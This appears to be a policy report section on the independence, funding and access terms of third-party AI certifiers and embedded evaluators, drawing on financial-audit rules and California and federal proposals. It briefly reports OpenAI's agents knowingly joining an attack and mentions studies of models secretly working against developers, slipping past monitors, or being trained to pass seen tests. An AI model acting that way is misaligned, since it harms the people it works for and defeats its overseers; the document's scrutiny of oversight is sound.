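| Level | Length | Cost | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
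|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's own statements, plus tests of one system | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Evidence the auditor gathers from samples of the company's work | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Access to all the company's activities, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
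| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Several separate teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and, in the near future, the second for the most advanced ones. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. They think that with enough investment, the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027. The third is the first level that requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor.

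METR's investigation of the July attack is hard to place on this scale. The team read unredacted records that a first-level auditor would seldom see, but it had only six days and depended on OpenAI to find the data. The computing alone cost about as much as an entire first-level audit.

The levels would make it harder for a developer to exaggerate what an audit proved. At the first level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A customer who saw only the word "certified" might think that the model could not help with them. Under the first text of SB 813, a certificate based on that audit would have given the developer the same defense in court as one based on years of monitoring. A legislature could instead reserve any legal protection for the higher levels, though no developer could earn it until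 auditors could work at those levels.

Several coauthors work for METR and other organizations that would perform these audits, and others, including Ball and an employee of Fathom, have supported private certification. They have an interest in a larger market for audits. Even so, their table of what each level cannot detect is a good argument against relying on the audits available now.

### What the evaluators asked for

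Higher levels of assurance require access that outsiders rarely get. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

Six days later, the evaluators replied with a public letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called on all frontier developers to embed several evaluation organizations with different expertise. Developers should not own or govern these organizations, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, and be free to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed the letter, according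 to Jefferson Public Radio.

The letter allows a developer to pay its evaluators and does not limit how much of their income comes from that developer. It is stricter about other business between them, which California's law only requires the state to consider as a possible conflict of interest.

Apollo Research, one of the evaluation groups, suggested that a developer state its safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. A claim such as "our monitors would detect a model that was secretly working against us" is specific enough for an evaluator to try to disprove. However, the developer would probably prefer to offer claims it expects to hold up. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the work may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

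Critics question whether the evaluators are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues, with several examples, that the forum's twelve member organizations have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he says the forum's detailed conflict-of-interest standard misses recent employment and pending job offers, and cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

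METR's admission about the July investigation supports the last point. Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations clearly captured by industry. That charge is harder to accept in METR's case, because METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had knowingly joined an attack and described in detail how OpenAI had limited its work.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, did not meet the evaluators' terms. Anthropic said it would pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the two companies had already run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but a critical report could still damage a valuable partnership.

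The next dispute was over what evaluators could publish. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over this, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve the whole text.

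An evaluator new to Anthropic therefore has less freedom than METR, which could make it harder for METR's competitors to establish themselves. A developer has good reason to be careful with evaluators it doesn't know, but the right to approve a report lets it do much more than remove secrets.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Six people from METR have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers or, in most cases, the design of the models. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand,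 and METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

These terms are much better than those of METR's two OpenAI reports. The team can look for problems that nobody at Anthropic has thought to mention, and a developer can't withhold an unfavorable conclusion by calling it confidential. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank.

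### Four pilot projects at OpenAI

OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason for the firings, employees who think they could be fired for talking to evaluators are likely to tell them less.

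On November 16, the day recommendations about embedded verifiers were due in California, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests, with a second project planned for early 2027. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

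The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the projects but argued that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short, the evaluators get less access than an employee has, and they don't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three fired researchers made the same complaint. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, so it could still widen them, but Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier.

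Publication rights differ by project. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to examine. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but cannot demand that a finding be removed merely because it is unfavorable.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a safety monitor for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs do not show it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but cannot publish what the engineer said.

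## How a certifier's independence could be tested

METR took no fee for investigating OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but it worried that outsiders might lose future access because of its report. A supervisor that asked only about fees would have missed this concern. It would do better to check six things separately: how much of a certifier's income comes from the developer, who owns shares in whom, where the certifier's staff worked before and hope to work next, whether the certifier helped write the safety plan it is judging, who controls its findings, and whether it needs the developer's goodwill to get access or computing power.

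Financial auditing has rules on most of these, because companies choose and pay their auditors too. The main sources are the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, the EU's 2014 audit regulation, and the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adds its own rules. The limits below apply to audits of listed companies. Under the code and the EU regulation, they also apply to audits of some other important institutions, such as banks.

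| What to check | Rule in financial auditing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Income from one client | Above 15% of the firm's fees for two years running, an outside review; after five years, the firm must give up the client | International code |
| Income from one client | Above 15% for three years running, the client's audit committee must consider safeguards; the firm can stay at most two more years | EU regulation |
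| Shares | None in the client for the firm, the audit team or their immediate families | SEC rules |
| Staff movement | No audit of a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the same firm in the past year | Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
| Long relationships | The lead partner leaves after five years and stays away for five | SEC rules |
| Other work for the client | Fees limited to 70% of the average audit fee over three years; some services banned | EU regulation |
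| Control over findings | A company that changes auditors must announce it within four business days and disclose recent disagreements | SEC rules |
| Access | An auditor without enough evidence must qualify its opinion or decline to give one | International auditing standards |

### Income and shares

The 15 percent rules give an accounting firm several years to find other clients. A certifier of frontier models might never find enough. If frontier developers provided all of its income in equal shares, it would need at least seven of them to keep each below 15 percent. With five, each would provide 20 percent, so the certifier would also need income from grants, governments or smaller AI companies.

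Research on financial auditing offers mixed evidence on whether incentives of this kind bias findings. Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) claims that this research shows a systematic bias in management's favor. But Reynolds and Francis's *Does Size Matter?* (2001) found no sign that local offices of the five largest US accounting firms were more lenient toward the clients they depended on most. By some measures they were stricter with those clients, perhaps because a failed audit of a large client brings a larger lawsuit. This result may not carry over to AI certifiers, which have less to fear from lawsuits, especially under the FRONTIER Act's immunity.

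It is easier to check whether a certifier's staff own shares in AI companies than whether they are lenient, but a ban on owning such shares would affect many of the people a certifier wants to hire. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors who come from AI companies often hold shares they cannot sell yet. A supervisor could bar these assessors from assessing their former employer's models but let them assess other companies' models.

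Shares in a competitor are a separate problem, because a rival gains from a harsh report. Bak-Coleman notes that the AI Evaluator Forum's conflict-of-interest standard requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling them. His example is Goodfire, which is working inside OpenAI. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, though the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it. Two American heart associations have a workable rule for the doctors who write their treatment guidelines. A doctor with ties to a maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

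### Staff who come and go

The forum's standard includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who resigned from the developer last week can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on METR's November 2026 assessment of the company, and that the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same document, so readers could take them into account, but the checklist question was too narrow. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests during the previous 48 months.

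California's AB 1405 bars auditors who examine a company's controls from assigning anyone who had "material responsibility" for the subject of the audit at that company in the preceding 12 months, according to Mondaq. A July 2025 version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing its audit (California Legislature). That rule matters at least as much, since an assessor may be more lenient toward a company they hope to join than toward one they chose to leave.

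Research on accountants does not settle how much harm is done when auditors take jobs with their clients. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director reported more accounting adjustments that looked suspicious and were more likely to narrowly meet analysts' profit forecasts. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no such pattern among companies that had hired financial executives from their auditors.

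The studies of partner rotation also disagree. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors in China corrected clients' accounts more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. But *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), which used confidential data from US inspections, found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner served, and little benefit from a new partner's fresh look.

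Rotation would also be more disruptive in frontier AI than in accounting, because a new assessor may need months to understand a developer's internal systems, while a new audit partner already knows how accounts work. A cooling-off rule is much less disruptive, since it only keeps one person off one assignment.

### Judging one's own advice

In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if its audit was strict. A simpler problem arises when an auditor examines something it designed. The EU regulation therefore forbids auditors to design a client's internal controls over its financial information in the year they audit or the year before.

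Researchers have mostly studied the size of the fees for other services, which is easier to measure. *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies paying higher fees showed more signs of manipulated profits. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) looked at struggling companies and found that auditors with high consulting fees were no less likely to warn that a client might go out of business. Neither result shows what happens when an auditor judges its own design.

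AI certifiers will often have to give some advice. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would recommend fixes and then check them, and banning this would make its reports much less useful. A reasonable limit would let a certifier explain that a virus test is too easy but require the developer to have someone else write a harder one. If the certifier wrote the new test itself and the test later proved inadequate, it would have to admit its own failure.

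### Control over findings and access

The SEC's rule on changing auditors would suit AI well. If a developer dismissed a certifier that wanted to report a serious flaw, a similar rule would require the developer to announce the change within four business days and disclose the disagreement, and the certifier could publish a letter correcting the developer's account. This would make certifier shopping visible while still letting developers replace slow or incompetent certifiers.

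Redactions need a different rule because some findings are too dangerous to publish. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* proposes letting developers correct errors, supply more evidence and identify security risks, but not block a conclusion they dislike. An independent reviewer with security expertise would settle disputes over what to withhold. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any material disagreement. Using a reviewer would add some delay and give one more person access to the secrets.

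A developer can also influence the findings by limiting what the assessor examines. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Even an assessor with no ties to its client can achieve little if its assignment leaves out the main danger. The center's guidelines also ask assessors to examine incentives inside AI companies, Jefferson Public Radio reported. A developer that hired an assessor only to test its chatbot would exclude that subject.

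Financial auditors can usually get the evidence they need because a client that withholds it risks the auditor declining to give an opinion, and the SEC normally won't accept accounts without one. An AI developer that turns away a voluntary evaluator loses very little, but the evaluator may lose most of its work. Some evaluators depend less on access. In the comments on *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" to the organization. A supervisor could ask each certifier what share of last year's work it could have done without the developer's permission.

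The developer's access to the test also matters, because a developer that sees the questions can train a model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot project in which, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. This protects the test without requiring anyone to publish confidential information about the model.

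### Who inspects the certifier

These rules depend on somebody checking compliance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose members the SEC appoints. Each year the board inspects accounting firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects the others at least every three years. Its inspectors select individual audits and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion.

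There is fairly good evidence that inspecting auditors improves their work. Some foreign governments barred inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, so only some auditors of US-listed foreign companies faced inspection. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux found that auditors who could be inspected gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, but the two groups of auditors did not show these differences before inspections began.

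Inspection did not make audits reliable, however. The board's staff estimated that 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023 lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. These firms were already subject to the independence rules, which shows that much bad work can have other causes, such as haste or lack of skill.

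Penalties may also be too small. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, notes that an accounting firm that audited FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000. He adds that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. A government with only three AI certifiers would have the same reason to avoid harsh penalties.

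An inspector of AI certifiers could read test logs, repeat some tests, and compare draft and final reports to see what changed after the developer read the draft. SB 813 requires an annual report from each independent verification organization but no such inspection. California's Government Operations Agency could still ask for the test logs and draft reports in its rules. Executive Order N-9-26 set an earlier deadline for those rules, May 1, 2027, according to Mondaq.

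### One certifier under five sets of rules

Suppose a certifier earns $6 million of its $10 million annual income from one developer. It helped write the developer's safety plan, and it now assigns an assessor who worked for the developer until eight months ago.

| Rules | 60% of income from the developer | Helped write the safety plan | Assessor left eight months ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Allowed unless the agency sets a limit | No specific rule; the agency must consider how conflicts are managed | No waiting period unless the agency sets one |
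| AB 1405 | No percentage; forbidden if the interest would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity | Cannot audit its own work on the plan | Forbidden if she had material responsibility for the subject of the audit |
| Illinois | No limit on fees; other payments might be a forbidden "financial interest" | No clear answer | No waiting period; the report must disclose conflicts |
| FRONTIER Act | No limit; the Under Secretary decides whether the certifier is independent | Left to the Under Secretary's rules | The certifier must check its staff's ties; the Under Secretary decides what follows |
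| Financial audit rules | Allowed at first, with outside review after two years and a limit of five | Forbidden if the plan is like the controls under audit | Cannot audit any period in which she worked there |

SB 813 leaves most of this to the agency. A certifier with a $6 million client would find it hard to meet the law's test that financial relationships "do not impact" its judgment, but the text of the law on GovBuddy does not forbid financial dependence. The agency could therefore defend either designating this certifier or refusing it.

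AB 1405 is clearer but may not apply. It covers audits of a company's internal controls, so it would plainly stop the certifier from auditing its own work on the safety plan. But if the developer hired the certifier only to attack a new model and see whether it helped with weapons, that work might not count as a "covered AI audit". An auditor checking the signatures on test results would then face stricter conflict-of-interest rules than a tester deciding whether the model is dangerous. AB 1405 also treats licensed accountants in good standing as meeting some of its independence requirements, so their obligations depend partly on their profession's own rules. Registration becomes compulsory only on January 1, 2029.

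The Illinois Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards," which arguably include the accountants' ban on judging one's own work. The Act doesn't say so, and a court might decide that the phrase covers only how to carry out an audit. The FRONTIER Act's unlicensed annual auditor would follow much the same rules as an Illinois auditor.

The accountants' rule on former staff is poorly suited to model testing. It would bar the assessor from auditing compliance with the plan for last year, when she still worked for the developer, but it would not clearly stop her from testing a model her former team had designed, if the developer began training it after she left. A waiting period of 12 or 24 months would be easier to apply.

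The certifier could solve its staffing problem by assigning someone else, and the developer could hire another organization to assess the safety plan. The income problem is much harder. To get down to 15 percent of its income, the certifier would have to cut the $6 million contract to about $700,000 or find another $30 million of work. Until then, its report could count as evidence for the developer in a California court. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

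### Levies, assignment and public evaluators

With a pooled levy, developers would no longer pay their certifiers directly. If five developers with combined annual revenue of $150 billion paid 0.02 percent of it into a fund, the fund would receive $30 million a year, enough for a $6 million assessment of each developer. Public companies already pay a levy that funds the US audit oversight board, though they still choose and pay their own auditors.

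The money is therefore affordable, but somebody has to set the budget and decide who receives it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign auditors to audits. The fees would be opt-in, which makes the plan easier to start. But a developer could presumably threaten to leave after a harsh audit, so the clearinghouse would depend on its largest contributors much as a certifier now depends on its clients. A compulsory levy would avoid this but would need a law. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, suggests that the EU and its member states also support assessors with grants and competitions, which would shift part of the cost to taxpayers.

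A levy also does little if the developer still picks its certifier, and the Gujarat experiment supports combining central payment with rechecks and assignment by a public body. The main drawback of assignment is that officials have to know what each certifier is good at. They might send a team that excels at cyberattacks to test a model's knowledge of biological viruses, or take three months to find the right team while the developer waits to release. The developer should be able to object to an assessor with a conflict of interest or weak security, but each extra ground for objection gives it back some control over who assesses it.

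Using public evaluators would eliminate private payment. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that outside evaluators have legitimacy because they are free of conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test for. Yet the institute thinks the science is "too nascent" for evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Employing evaluators publicly does not fix that or guarantee them access to models, as the institute found when Anthropic withheld one from it.

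Governments would have to pay salaries that compete with those of AI companies. A government that wants its country to win the AI race may also not welcome a report that delays a leading domestic company. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of US federal agencies, which is one reason it prefers accredited private auditors under federal oversight.

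The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes another objection, that if one public body both wrote a standard and tested models against it, no outsider would be in a position to catch its errors. It suggests using federally funded research centers, private organizations that work for the government under long-term contracts. Their income would not depend on AI developers, though it would depend on the government departments that fund them.

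Strict independence rules could also disqualify most of the organizations able to do the work. Suppose ten organizations can properly test whether a model helps with biological weapons. Six earn more than 15 percent of their income from the developer, and two of the other four have hired one of the developer's employees in the past year. A rule that excludes organizations for either tie would leave only two, and both may be busy. Four would remain if the rule kept the former employees off the assignment instead of excluding the organizations that hired them.

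Supervisors may have few certifiers to choose from even without such rules. Connecticut's 2026 AI law creates a pilot in which the state can approve at most five IVOs, according to AI Frontiers. A supervisor could immediately ban certifiers from charging contingent fees, owning shares in the client or reviewing their own work, since these rules exclude few competent organizations. If a certifier depends on one client for much of its income, the supervisor could follow the accountants' approach and require an outside reviewer until the certifier finds other clients. In the example, a second team not chosen by the developer could spend $300,000 repeating the most important tests done under the $6 million contract.
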